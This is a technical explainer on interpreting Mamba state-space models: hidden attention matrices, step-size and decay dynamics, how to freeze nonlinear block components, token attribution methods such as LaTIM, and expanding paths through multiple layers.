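*Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2025) expresses softmax attention and Mamba-2 as special cases of one formula. Softmax weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Mamba-2 uses the score directly, so a weight can be negative, and the layer then subtracts the earlier token's value. Its weights also don't have to sum to a fixed total. If three tokens have equal softmax weights and a fourth arrives with the same score, each weight drops from a third to a quarter. In Mamba-2, the fourth token's score doesn't change the other three weights, but its decay does.

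Ignoring a token is harder for a layer without a softmax. Softmax attention can ignore a token whose score is well below the others, but in Mamba the read vector has to be orthogonal to what remains of the token's write vector. Sieber and colleagues prove that a nonzero read vector with n entries can be orthogonal to at most n − 1 linearly independent keys (write vectors, in Mamba), or 15 for a state size of 16. They also trained small models on two synthetic tasks, changing only the function applied to the scores, and accuracy rose with the share of weights near zero. Because the models otherwise followed standard attention, the experiment is better evidence about that function than about Mamba.

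Sieber and colleagues argue that recurrent layers make up for this with their step sizes and decays. A step size near zero keeps a token out of the state, which hides it from every later query. In *Beyond State Capacity*, changing the step sizes of about ten tokens could move a Mamba-2 model's retrieval accuracy between almost zero and almost perfect. But the step size also controls forgetting, so a layer can't write a token strongly without erasing what came before, except in state entries where A is close to zero.

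In the one-entry case where the recurrence reduces to a gate, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t, this coupling brings back a kind of competition between tokens. Token j's weight in the state is g_j times the product of all later factors (1 − g_k). These weights are never negative, and their sum, 1 − (1 − g_1)(1 − g_2) ⋯ (1 − g_t), is at most 1. The newest token gets weight g_t, and the older tokens together get at most 1 − g_t. With general read and write vectors, these limits no longer hold in general, but later tokens still have an advantage.

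### One token can clear the state

*How Many Heads Make an SSM?* (Ghodsi, 2025) describes an attention weight as a function of two tokens, and a selective state-space weight as one that includes a product over every token between them. The description of attention is slightly loose, because the softmax denominator depends on the whole row. That denominator cancels in the ratio of two weights from the same row, so the ratio depends only on the query and the two keys. In Mamba-2, the corresponding ratio also includes the decays of all tokens after the earlier source, up to and including the later one. In Mamba-1, tokens after both sources can also change the ratio, because the state entries decay at different rates.

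Decays also give the layer information about position. Sieber and colleagues prove that without decays (or some other change to the state at each token), identical inputs at different positions receive identical weights, so the model needs separate position signals.

An intervening token can shrink the weights of all earlier tokens for every later read vector, which no key can do in softmax attention. Suppose that all state entries have A = −1 and that ten earlier tokens would each have a weight of 0.1 for some read vector. If a token with a step size of 5 then arrives, its decay is e^(−5) = 0.0067, so each of the ten weights falls to 0.00067. The same factor applies to every later read vector, whatever the ten tokens' write vectors were, and even if no later token reads the new one because every later read vector is orthogonal to its write vector.

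For comparison, take ten tokens in attention that each score 2 before the softmax. A new token can reduce their combined share to 0.67%, but only for a query that gives the new key a score of about 9.3, and the new token then receives the other 99.3%. For a query that gives the new key a score of 0, the ten older tokens still receive 98.7%. Their keys and values stay in memory, so a later query can return to them, whereas information that Mamba erases is lost permanently.

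Gu and Dao consider it an advantage that Mamba can reset its state at the boundary between unrelated documents packed into one training sequence. A transformer needs a special mask to keep such documents apart.

In Mamba-1, however, a large step size clears all state entries of a channel together, except any whose A is close to zero. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) show that this is a problem in their version of the induction task, where the model must report for each token what followed its most recent earlier occurrence. When a token gets a new successor, the layer should drop the old one and keep the successors of all other tokens. Huang and colleagues changed the layer so that the step size varies by state entry instead of by channel. They prove that a single layer then solves the task with an embedding size of twice the vocabulary size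 and a state size equal to the vocabulary size. In their experiments, the changed layer did as well as Mamba or better at every size they tried.

### How fast the memory fades

Huang and colleagues measure memory by how much the state at token t responds to a small change in the input at token j. For a single channel without the short convolution, and one state entry with A = −λ, the response is

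∂h_t/∂x_j = exp(−λ (Δ_(j+1) + ⋯ + Δ_t)) · (terms that depend only on the text up to j)

In S4D, a simplified S4 whose parameters don't depend on the input, every step size is 1, so the response shrinks by the same factor at each token. Mamba's response also shrinks exponentially, but with the sum of the step sizes instead of the number of tokens. Tokens with tiny step sizes barely shrink it, which Huang and colleagues describe as "freezing time".

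The exponential factor is the same in the live and the frozen layer, so all the error from holding the selection values fixed is in the second factor. In this setting, a frozen layer has the correct rate of forgetting on the recorded text, even where its estimate of how much a token mattered to begin with is wrong.

Huang and colleagues then ask when the memory survives indefinitely. They find that if λ times the sum of all step sizes never exceeds some constant c, the response stays at or above e^(−c) times the token's immediate effect through its own write. They leave out the token's effect on older content through its decay. That effect can have the opposite sign and cancel the first, so the bound is safe only where the omitted effect is small, or for the first token, when the state is still empty. Over an infinite sequence, the condition also requires the step sizes to shrink towards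 zero. Real texts are finite, so they don't require this. With λ = 1, 37% of the immediate effect through the write remains after a thousand tokens with a step size of 0.001.

For softmax attention, Huang and colleagues derive a bound that falls in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than an exponential. Ren and colleagues find a similar contrast when they ask how well a query must match a token for the layer to copy that token's value. For softmax attention, a match score that grows with the logarithm of the distance is enough. For Mamba, their sufficient score grows like (1/a)^(L−1), where a is the smallest decay factor after the source and L is the distance to the farthest token that matches well. At L = 100, this factor is 2.7 if a = 0.99 and about 34,000 if a = 0.9. This suggests that long-range copying depends on keeping the decays very close to 1, but it doesn't prove it, because the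 conditions are only sufficient and Mamba might be able to copy with a lower score.

Models learn to do this when the task rewards it. Huang and colleagues trained single layers, without convolution or output gate, to report the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. Mamba reached 100% accuracy when the input included each token's position, and 8% when it didn't. In such a layer the step size depends only on the current token, so it can't depend on whether that token is the fifth unless the input includes positions. S4D stayed at 8 to 9% with or without them. Across tasks of this kind, the successful Mamba models mostly had decays near 0 before the token they had to keep and near 1 from that token on.

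Huang and colleagues also prove how well a layer can approximate functions through such switching. If the step size is very large before a chosen position and near zero afterwards, the layer's weights form a step function of position, and a few of these step functions can be combined into sharper shapes. With N state entries, the layer can approximate a function with m jumps to an error of order 2^(−N/3m), compared with order 1/N for S4D. Their proof uses a layer in which the step size controls only forgetting. In Mamba, a near-zero step size would also stop the layer from writing the later tokens into its state.

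### Recall through B and C alone

At the other extreme, Huang and colleagues construct a layer in which the step sizes and decays play no part in routing information. The task is multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads κ key-value pairs, then sees the keys again in a different order, mixed with noise, and must output each key's value.

In their Mamba-1 construction, every step size is 1 and A is 0, so nothing fades and the state is a running sum. A real Mamba can only approach this, because its A is always negative. Each key and each value has its own direction in the embedding, with length 2 for keys and 1 for values. The short convolution adds the previous token's vector to twice the current one and subtracts 1 from every entry, and a ReLU then sets negative entries to 0. At a value that follows its key, the key's entry is 2 − 1 = 1 and the value's entry is 2 − 1 = 1, so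 both stay positive. At a key that follows a value, the key's entry is 4 − 1 = 3 and the value's is 1 − 1 = 0, so the layer can't store a value under the wrong key. B and C both pick out the key entries. When the layer writes a value, B puts it in the part of the state reserved for its key, and when the key appears again as a query, C reads that part.

This layer needs a state size of κ and an embedding size of order κ + log |V|, where |V| is the number of possible values. Mamba-2 computes B, C and the value stream with separate convolutions, so B can use the previous token while the value stream holds the current one. Huang and colleagues state much smaller sizes for Mamba-2, log κ for the state and log κ + log |V| for the embedding. They also solve the task using S4D with a state size of 1 and an embedding size of order κ log |V|. That version has no selection values, and the output gate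 does the retrieval. Success at recall therefore does not prove that a model routes information through B and C.

The sizes for Mamba-2 can't hold for large κ. Koren and colleagues prove that, at fixed numerical precision, the product of state size and embedding size must grow at least in proportion to κ log |V|, because the state has to contain all κ answers. In a simplified linear Mamba, this growth rate is also enough for recall with high probability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small overlaps between nearly orthogonal keys can add up and corrupt the answer when there are many keys and most values are the same. Their experiments used at most 32 pairs and gave Mamba-2 a state size of 8 ln κ, which is about 28 for 32 pairs. It is hard to distinguish logarithmic from linear growth at that scale.

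### Reading a first layer from its weights

For the first layer of a transformer without position signals, an analyst can compute the QK table without running the model. Koren and colleagues build the corresponding table for a one-layer Mamba without its nonlinear functions, step sizes, decays and output gate. Their short convolution covers two tokens and is linear, so they can fold it into the embedding. Each side of the table then lists every token twice, once as the current token and once as the previous one, which gives four blocks. In their recall circuit, only the block that matches the querying token with the token before the stored value should be nonzero. A linear model they trained on recall came close to this pattern.

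The convolution by itself only makes the table bigger. With Mamba's usual window of four tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have 16 blocks and 40 billion entries in total.

The SiLU that follows the convolution is a more serious obstacle, because it prevents the analyst from splitting a window into separate contributions from each token. If two tokens each add 1 to a channel, SiLU turns the sum into 1.76, but applying it to each token separately and adding the results gives 1.46. Leaving the function out can also remove the mechanism the analyst is looking for. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the ReLU cleans up the stored pairs. With SiLU in place, the write vector, read vector and step sizes in a first Mamba-1 layer are still fixed functions of a four-token window. The analyst can compute them for any given window, but a table covering every window would need about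 6 × 10^18 entries.

Mamba-2's step sizes are easier to read. Huang and colleagues' side-by-side description of the two blocks shows that Mamba-2 computes them directly from the block's input, before any convolution. In the first layer, that input is the normalized embedding of a single token. For a layer with 32 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000, a table of 1.6 million numbers therefore holds every possible step size, and A turns each into a decay. From the weights alone, an analyst can list the tokens that make a given head reset its state and those that it nearly skips. Mamba-3 has no short convolution, so its first-layer write and read vectors, before rotation, should also depend on one token each.

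To calculate the weight between two positions, the analyst needs the text between them as well as these tables, because every token in that text contributes a decay.

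## What the layer carries, and what else must be held fixed

A hidden attention matrix gives the strength of the link between two tokens, but not what passes along it. In a transformer head, the OV matrix W_O W_V determines what passes. In a Mamba block, the projections on either side of the recurrence play the corresponding role. Let u_j be the normalized vector that enters the block at token j. The input projection W_in maps u_j to the value stream, and the output projection W_out maps the recurrence's output back to the residual stream. We ignore the rest of the block for now.

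### One direction in, one direction out

Channel d of a Mamba-1 block takes a single number from each token, r_dᵀ u_j, where r_d is row d of W_in. The recurrence adds these numbers up with the weights α^d_ij, and the total multiplies o_d, which is column d of W_out. At token i, the channel therefore adds

Σ_j α^d_ij o_d (r_dᵀ u_j)

to the residual stream. In the notation that Elhage and colleagues use for attention heads, this is α^d ⊗ o_d r_dᵀ, with o_d r_dᵀ in the place of W_O W_V. In the 370-million-parameter model, that matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, but its rank is one. The channel reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction.

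In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share one hidden attention matrix, so their terms combine into

α^h ⊗ W_out^h W_in^h

where W_in^h contains the head's rows of W_in, and W_out^h its columns of W_out. With 64 channels, the product has rank at most 64. A transformer head has the same form, and Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for one.

Because a Mamba-1 channel is rank one, its direct effect always changes the same logits in the same proportions, and the token it carries determines only the amount and the sign. One channel can still copy a choice between two names if "John" gives a positive number, "Mary" gives a negative one, and the write direction raises "John" and lowers "Mary". To copy from a longer list of names, the block needs several channels that pick out the same earlier token at the same time. A Mamba-2 head can copy from such a list with a single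 hidden attention matrix.

In exchange, a Mamba-1 channel is much easier to tabulate. Its expanded OV table, W_U o_d r_dᵀ W_E, is the outer product of two lists with one entry per vocabulary token. The first list gives the channel's effect on each logit, and the second gives the amount each token puts into the channel. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the two lists contain 100,000 numbers, while the full table contains 2.5 billion.

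Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of this table to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copy. A Mamba-1 channel's table has rank one, so it has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, which is the dot product of the two lists. The sign of this eigenvalue isn't enough to show whether the channel copies. A transformer head whose OV matrix copies will copy whatever it attends to, but a Mamba channel with a positive eigenvalue suppresses what it carries when the weight is negative.

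Mamba and transformers also differ in what counts as a unit. W_O and W_V affect a transformer head's output only through their product W_O W_V, so rotating the value vectors and undoing the rotation in W_O leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't work in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, because the block applies several operations to each channel separately between its input and output projections. Some of these operations are nonlinear, so the block stays nonlinear even when the step sizes, decays, write vectors and read vectors are held constant.

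### Between the two projections

**The short convolution** is already linear. Each channel's four filter weights and bias are the same for every text, so the analyst has nothing to record. However, the convolution mixes tokens j−3 to j into the value stream at position j, so a large α_ij may be due to any of them.

To get weights for the tokens themselves, the analyst multiplies α by a banded matrix M that contains the filter. In the earlier three-token example, the last row of α was 0.5, 2 and 2 times ln 2. If a filter took half of the current token and half of the previous one, and the recurrence kept the same weights, the tokens' own weights would be 1.25, 2 and 1 times ln 2. The first token would count for more than the third, although its entry in α is only a quarter as large.

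Each channel has its own filter, so the Mamba-2 head has four OV matrices instead of one. These are W_out^h F_k W_in^h for k = 0 to 3, where F_k is the diagonal matrix of the head's filter weights for the token k steps back. Each matrix is paired with a copy of α shifted by k positions.

**The SiLU after the convolution** is nonlinear. Since SiLU(z) = z σ(z), the analyst can record σ(z) for every channel and position and treat it as a constant factor. This reproduces the recorded output exactly but gets the slope wrong. At z = 1, the true slope is 0.93, but the fixed factor gives 0.73. At z = −2, the true slope is −0.09, but the fixed factor gives 0.12. The sign is wrong wherever z is below about −1.28, where SiLU reaches its minimum.

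**The output gate** multiplies each channel of the recurrence's output by an entry of g_i = SiLU(W_gate u_i), where W_gate is the second input projection. Recording g_i gives one constant per channel and token. In Mamba-1, g_i rescales the channel's write direction and, since SiLU can fall to −0.28, sometimes reverses it. In a Mamba-2 head, the gate puts a diagonal matrix between the projections, W_out^h diag(g_i) W_in^h, so the OV matrix varies with the reading token, whereas a transformer head has the same OV matrix for every token and every text.

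The gate at token i depends only on the vector at token i, so freezing it removes no influence of earlier tokens within one block. It does remove the current token's influence on which channels get through. In the S4D layer that Huang and colleagues constructed for recall, the gate performs all the retrieval. Analysing that layer with the gate frozen would show which token the answer came from, but not how the query selected it. Freezing the gate also credits the whole product of the gate and the recurrence's output to the recurrence, whereas the attribution method MambaLRP divides the credit between the two branches.

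**Normalization** occurs once in a Mamba-1 block and twice in a Mamba-2 block. The first comes before the input projections, and the analyst treats it as in a transformer, by folding its learned weights into W_in and W_gate and recording the denominator for each token. If another layer doubled the entire residual vector at some token, normalization would cancel the change in the live block, but in the frozen block, where the denominator is fixed, that token's contribution would double. The frozen block also lacks competition within a token's vector, where a large addition from one layer shrinks everything the other layers wrote there.

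Mamba-2's second normalization comes after the gate and just before W_out. Its denominator depends on a whole group of channels, each carrying information from all earlier tokens. Freezing this denominator therefore prevents any earlier token from rescaling the others' contributions through it. Comparisons between channels in the same group at the same token are still sound, because they share the recorded denominator.

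### One matrix for the whole block

Wolf and colleagues combine most of these operations into one matrix per channel:

H = W′ α Z M

The matrices act from right to left. M applies the short convolution, Z multiplies by the recorded values of σ, α is the hidden attention matrix, and W′ applies the recorded output gate. Z and W′ are diagonal because they act on each position separately. For Mamba-2, Wolf and colleagues add another diagonal matrix in front to hold the denominators of the second normalization. Their printed formula for the denominator subtracts the mean first, but Mamba-2 divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For an exact replay, the analyst should therefore record the denominator that the model used.

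They write in the body of the paper that H covers the entire Mamba layer, but in the abstract they claim only "most of their sub-components", which is more accurate. H omits the first normalization, the biases, and the learned multiple of the current input that the block adds after the recurrence. They also leave out the input and output projections because these don't mix tokens.

For a map of which tokens influence which, the projections are indeed dispensable. Path expansion needs them, because they hold the OV part. Putting the missing pieces back gives the whole frozen Mamba-1 block, apart from a constant term for the convolution's bias:

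Σ_d W′_d (α^d + D_d Id) Z_d M_d N ⊗ o_d r_dᵀ

Here D_d is the learned multiple for channel d, and N is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each token is one over the first normalization's denominator. The formula applies directly to the residual stream, with the normalization's learned weights folded into r_d. Every operation between the projections is on the left of the ⊗ sign, where it changes how much of each token arrives. The pair of directions on the right depends only on the weights. A Mamba-1 channel therefore still separates where information goes from what it does, with a longer product in place of α.

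A Mamba-2 head doesn't keep this separation. Its 64 channels share α but differ in their filters, recorded σ values and gates, so the whole-block matrices differ too. A block with 2,048 channels has only 32 hidden attention matrices but still has 2,048 matrices H. Describing the head as a unit therefore requires an OV matrix that varies with the pair of tokens.

It is hard to tell from the available tests how much each factor matters. Wolf and colleagues used H for a small vision Mamba to outline objects in images, and removed the factors one at a time. Pixel accuracy fell from 79.6% to 79.3% without the SiLU factor, to 75.1% without the gate, and to 70.0% without the convolution. Yet α alone reached 72.4%, more than the version that lacked only the convolution. The factors evidently interact, and how well H outlines objects is at best indirect evidence of how accurate a decomposition is.

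### Dividing the output among tokens

In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) want a vector T_i(j) for each pair of tokens that gives token j's contribution to the block's output at token i. In a transformer, such vectors follow directly from the frozen attention pattern. The SiLU after Mamba's convolution prevents this because it is not additive. Their method, LaTIM, works around the problem in five steps.

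1. Write the convolution's output at each position as a sum over the tokens in its window. The token k steps back contributes F_k W_in u_(j−k), with F_k now covering all channels in the block.
2. Unroll the recurrence, so that its output is a weighted sum of SiLU values, and add the learned multiple of the current input to the diagonal weights.
3. Replace the SiLU of each sum by a sum of separate terms, f(F_k W_in u_(j−k)), for some stand-in function f.
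4. Collect all the terms that come from token j. The token enters the recurrence at positions j to j+3, so there are up to four of them, each with its own column of α. (The indices printed in the paper are slightly off here.)
5. Multiply by the recorded gate, in Mamba-2 also by the recorded scale of the second normalization, and apply W_out.

Pitorro and Treviso add the convolution's bias to only one term, so it is counted once, and leave out the constant offset of the second normalization because it belongs to no token. The resulting vectors have the same dimension as the residual stream. The analyst can use their lengths as scores, or multiply them by W_U to see their direct effect on the logits.

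How closely the token vectors sum to a layer's real output depends on the choice of f. Pitorro and Treviso compared first-, second- and third-order polynomial approximations of SiLU around zero with SiLU itself applied to each term. They measured the average difference between each layer's real output and the sum of the token vectors, using sentences from a translation dataset. Applying SiLU to each term gave the lowest error in every layer of both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

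They call this surprising and don't explain it, but the algebra suggests a reason. A stand-in can fail by being a poor copy of SiLU or by not being additive. The first-order approximation, z/2, is additive but a poor copy: at z = 4 it gives 2 where SiLU gives 3.93, and at z = −4 it gives −2 where SiLU gives −0.07. The second-order approximation, z/2 + z²/4, is a good copy only near zero and isn't additive either. (The third-order one is the same polynomial, because SiLU has no cubic term at zero.) Termwise SiLU uses the exact function, so its only error comes from not being additive, and that error is very small if one token dominates the window. When b is zero, SiLU(a) + SiLU(b) is exactly SiLU(a + b). The error is also small when both terms are large and have the same sign.

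Applying SiLU to each token's contribution separately is inaccurate when the contributions cancel. If one token adds 3 to a channel and another subtracts 2, the true value is SiLU(1) = 0.73, but the separate terms are 2.86 and −0.24, which sum to 2.62.

Wolf and colleagues' recorded factor avoids this error. With σ(1) = 0.73 held constant, the two tokens receive 2.19 and −1.46, which sum to exactly 0.73. The same is true for any window, so an exact division among tokens requires only one more recorded constant per channel and position, not a stand-in function. Pitorro and Treviso did not include this option in their comparison.

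An exact sum doesn't make the individual shares correct. In the live function, removing the second token would raise the value by 2.13, and removing the first would lower it by 0.97. The recorded factor implies changes of 1.46 and 2.19 respectively, and termwise SiLU implies 0.24 and 2.86. The recorded factor is closer for both tokens but still gives the wrong order by size of effect.

The recorded factor is also better suited to path expansion. With f = SiLU, a token's contribution is a nonlinear function of its vector. That vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and applying SiLU to each term gives no exact way to divide the contribution among them. An analyst can therefore use standard LaTIM to identify which token mattered to a layer, but cannot multiply its terms out through several layers.

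### Retraining without the SiLU

Pitorro and Treviso also tried removing the nonlinearity f from the model, so that the block passes the convolution's output straight to the recurrence. The token vectors then sum exactly to the real output, provided the selection values, the gate and the normalization scales are still held constant.

They started from the released Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and continued training it on educational web text for 33,000 steps, or about a billion tokens. During this training, they gradually blended the SiLU into the identity. The identity's share grew with the square of the number of steps, reaching a quarter halfway through the transition and 100% when the learning rate began its final decline. They then fine-tuned the model on German-to-English translation and compared it with three other models.

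| Measure | SiLU, original model | SiLU, continued training | ReLU | No function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (COMET) | 83.4 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Alignment error | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Decomposition error, layers 0–16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Decomposition error, layers 16–32 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Decomposition error, layers 32–48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

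The alignment error measures how badly the token scores match the word alignments between the two languages. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

The model without the function translates almost as well as the others. The SiLU model that received the same additional training, which is the fairest comparison, scores 0.3 points higher. At least for this task and model size, the rest of the network can make up for most of what the SiLU contributes. ReLU was worse than no function in both translation quality and decomposition error.

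It is less clear whether the error of standard LaTIM is large, because the table gives absolute differences and Pitorro and Treviso don't report the size of the outputs. The error may increase with depth only because later layers produce larger outputs. Removing the error entirely did not improve the alignment score over the SiLU model with continued training, which suggests that the approximation does little harm when finding the source word for a translated word. A path analysis depends on the vectors themselves, so it may be more sensitive to the error.

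The retrained model is also a different model from the released Mamba-2. Its exact decomposition explains its own outputs, but anyone using it to understand the released model would first have to show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

### What Mamba-3 takes off the list

*Mamba-3* removes the short convolution and the SiLU that follows it, for simplicity and performance rather than interpretability. The value stream is therefore a linear projection of the normalized residual stream. Some two-token mixing remains inside the recurrence, but the hidden attention matrix already includes it. Models with only Mamba-3 and MLP layers also drop the second normalization, because normalizing the write and read vectors was enough to keep large training runs stable.

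Besides the selection values, only the first normalization and the output gate still need freezing. In the single-input, single-output version, token j's contribution to a head's output at token i is

α_ij W_out^h diag(g_i) W_in^h u_j

The OV matrix still depends on the reading token through the gate, but it no longer depends on the token that the head reads from. The four shifted copies of α are also gone.

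The multi-input, multi-output variant has 16 hidden attention matrices per head, but they all use the same small part of the residual stream. To save parameters, the model computes one input projection per head and rescales its channels with learned constants to get the four inputs. It combines the four outputs in the same way before a single output projection. With a head width of 64, the head still reads from and writes to at most 64 dimensions.

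Hybrid models, which mix Mamba-3 layers with attention layers, may need the extra normalization. In a hybrid with 1.5 billion parameters, one version of this normalization raised accuracy from 9.4% to 96.0% on a retrieval task at twice the training length. The normalization adds another denominator to record, but the frozen layer is still linear.

The MLP layers are a bigger problem. Mamba-3 models alternate recurrent blocks with MLP layers, whereas the original Mamba has none. Mamba-3 removes the convolution's SiLU from the recurrent block, but a path through the model now also has to cross the MLP layers, which are nonlinear and which Elhage and colleagues left out of their transformers.

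## Following paths through several layers

The original Mamba has no MLP layers, so every block becomes linear once an analyst records the selection values, output gates, normalization denominators and SiLU factors and holds them fixed. The analyst can then multiply out the whole stack.

### Two blocks multiplied out

Let G^d stand for everything to the left of the ⊗ sign in the formula for a frozen Mamba-1 block, that is, channel d's hidden attention matrix together with the convolution, the gate and the other recorded factors. The first block then adds F₁ = Σ_d G^d ⊗ o_d r_dᵀ to the residual stream, and the second block adds F₂, the same kind of sum over its own channels e. A model with these two blocks computes

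logits = (Id ⊗ W_U)(Id + F₂)(Id + F₁)(Id ⊗ W_E) t

apart from constants due to the convolution biases and a recorded rescaling of each token's logits by the final normalization. Expanding the product gives four kinds of term:

- Direct path: Id ⊗ W_U W_E
- First block only: Σ_d G^d ⊗ W_U o_d r_dᵀ W_E
- Second block only: Σ_e G^e ⊗ W_U o_e r_eᵀ W_E
- Both blocks: Σ_(d,e) G^e G^d ⊗ (r_eᵀ o_d) W_U o_e r_dᵀ W_E

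The direct path relates each token to its likely successors, as in a transformer. In the single-block terms, a channel moves information from an earlier token's embedding to the current position and then to the logits. Information on the "second block only" path bypasses the first block, but the name is a little misleading because the first block helped set the second block's selection values in the run on which the analyst recorded G^e.

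In the last term, channel d carries a signal from token j to an intermediate token k, and channel e carries it on to token i. The factor r_eᵀ o_d is a single number, determined by the weights alone, that measures how strongly channel e reads the direction channel d writes. In the 370-million-parameter model, each pair of blocks has about 4.2 million of these numbers, one per pair of channels. In Mamba-2, a pair of heads with 64 channels each has 64 × 64 such numbers. The other factors on the right are the lists that already describe the two channels separately, by giving what each token puts into channel d and how channel e affects each logit.

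The strength of the link between tokens j and i is an entry of the matrix product G^e G^d, which sums over all intermediate tokens k from j to i. The product can weight tokens quite differently from either factor. Suppose both layers have a state of one number, a constant decay a, and write and read vectors equal to 1, with no convolution or gate. Each layer gives a token n steps back the weight aⁿ. The product gives it (n + 1)aⁿ, because there are n + 1 intermediate tokens and each contributes aⁿ. With a = 0.9, each layer weights the current token most, but the two-layer path weights the tokens eight and nine steps back most, at 3.87 each compared with 1 for the current token.

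No single layer with a one-number state could produce these weights. With a = 1/2, the block of weights linking the first two of four tokens to the last two has rows (1/4, 1/2) and (1/8, 1/4) in either layer, so one row is a multiple of the other. In the product, the rows are (3/4, 1) and (1/2, 3/4), which are linearly independent, so a single recurrence would need a state of two numbers. Dao and Gu note that the state sizes of chained state-space models add up in this way, and *On semi-separability and differentiation matrices* (2025) proves that the sum is an upper limit on the size needed. The limit holds because information from the first part of a text can reach the second only through the first layer's state or the second layer's, so the rank of the combined block is at most the sum of the two layers' ranks.

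In a real Mamba-1 block, the short convolution can also carry information across the boundary, which can raise the rank by up to 3. A path through one channel in each of 48 blocks could therefore need a state of 48 × (16 + 3) = 912 numbers. Long paths can move information in patterns that no single channel could produce.

### Counting the paths

At each layer, a path either bypasses the layer or goes through one of its H units, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. A Mamba-2 configuration on Hugging Face has 64 layers with 80 heads each, so counting each head as a unit gives 81^64 paths, or about 10^122. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 has 48 blocks with 2,048 channels each, so counting each channel as a unit gives about 10^159 paths.

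Only the shortest paths are few enough to be manageable. The Mamba-2 configuration has 5,120 paths through exactly one head and about 13 million through two, but 21 billion through three. Nearly all of the 10^122 paths are very long, and on average a path bypasses fewer than one of the 64 layers.

These counts don't measure how many paths matter. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), for instance, reports that two automated search methods found only sparse graphs of connections for one task. But an analyst can't find out how many paths matter by listing them and checking each one.

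### Removing long paths without listing them

Elhage and colleagues measure the combined effect of all paths of a given length by rerunning the model several times with its attention patterns fixed. In each run, they replace what the heads add to the residual stream with the outputs saved from the previous run. For a Mamba model, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Run the model on a text. Save the selection values, SiLU factors, output gates and normalization denominators.
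2. Run it again with the saved values inserted. Let every block compute its output and save it, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. The logits now contain only the direct path. Record the loss, a measure of prediction error.
3. Run it again with the same saved values. Every block computes and saves a new output, but adds the output it saved in step 2. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run.

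In step 2, every block receives only the embedding, so its saved output contains the paths through that block alone. Adding these outputs in step 3 gives the direct path plus all paths through one block. In the same step, each block receives the embedding and the single-block outputs of the blocks below it, so the output it saves also contains the two-block paths that end there. Each further run adds paths one block longer. For 64 layers, 66 runs cover all 10^122 paths. The last run must reproduce the original loss, which provides a check on the code.

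If the analyst saved only the selection values, removing some paths would also change the gates and normalization denominators. A change in loss could then come from the missing paths or from those other changes.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the newly added paths contribute beyond the shorter ones. It measures their combined effect, so it can be close to zero even if individual paths have large effects that cancel. The drop also depends on the order in which the groups are added, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits.

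This test showed Elhage and colleagues that virtual heads, the paths through two heads, mattered little in their two-layer transformer. They then split the single-head paths by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads were the most worth studying. The number of two-head paths grows with the square of the number of layers, and they speculate that such paths matter much more in large models. They later corrected a separate diagram that had understated how much the heads in the two-layer model use one another's outputs. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only that diagram, not the test on path lengths.

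Nobody appears to have published this test for a Mamba model, so it remains unknown how much its long paths contribute.

The closest existing method is a variant of LaTIM in which Pitorro and Treviso turn each block's token vectors into a table of non-negative shares that sum to one for each position. They multiply the tables of successive blocks to trace every position back to the input tokens, then combine the result with each block's direct effect on the chosen logit. This gives one score per input token, which merges paths of all lengths. Two opposing routes from a token to an intermediate position also can't cancel as they could in the model, because the shares are never negative.

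### What an earlier layer can change in a later one

Like the original algorithm, the Mamba version measures only what passes through the value stream. An earlier layer can also affect a later one by changing its read vectors, write vectors or step sizes, but freezing holds these constant. The routes through the value stream, read vectors and write vectors correspond to the three kinds of composition in a transformer.

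| What the earlier layer changes | Transformer counterpart | Later weights that change | Visible after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value stream | V-composition | None | Yes |
| Read vector C at token i | Q-composition | Row i | No |
| Write vector B at token j | K-composition | Column j | No |
| Step size at token k | None | Column k, and all weights from tokens before k to tokens from k onwards | No |

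In Mamba-1, a single change to the value stream can travel along all four routes that the table lists separately, because the selection values depend on that stream.

Heads share B and C, so the routes through them are also less specific than Q- and K-composition, which can redirect one head without affecting the others. In the Mamba-2 configuration above, a change to C at one token affects that token's row in all 80 of a layer's hidden attention matrices. An earlier layer can control a single head only through that head's step size.

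Changing a token's step size affects far more weights than changing its B or C. In a text of 1,000 tokens, changing the read vector C at token 500 changes 500 weights in a head's matrix, and changing the write vector B there changes 501. Changing the step size affects those same 501 weights, because it scales how strongly the layer writes the token. It also changes the decay at token 500, which affects about 250,000 weights that link earlier tokens to token 500 and those after it.

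Composition through the step size has no transformer counterpart, because a larger step size at token k weakens all tokens before k relative to all tokens after it, for every later read vector. Changing a key in a transformer doesn't change the relative weights of the other tokens in an attention row.

Suppose the first block detects the end of a quotation and writes a mark at that token. In one second-block head, this mark raises the input to the softplus from −5 to 5. With A = −1, the head's decay falls from 0.993 to 0.007, and the head loses almost all it had stored about the quotation. With the selection values frozen, the expansion shows the head clearing its state at this token, but it contains no path linking that clearing to the words that led the first block to write the mark.

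In Mamba-2, an analyst can recover part of this missing account. No convolution comes before the step sizes, so the quantity inside the softplus is linear in the residual stream once the denominators are fixed. It can therefore be expanded into a sum over paths in the same way as a logit, with the head's step-size weights in place of W_U. This would show which tokens and earlier heads raised or lowered the step size, given the frozen values of the layers below. Write and read vectors are harder to expand because the convolution and its SiLU come between them and the residual stream.

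Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of their algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition. A variant for Mamba could likewise recompute the step sizes in every run and keep everything else fixed.

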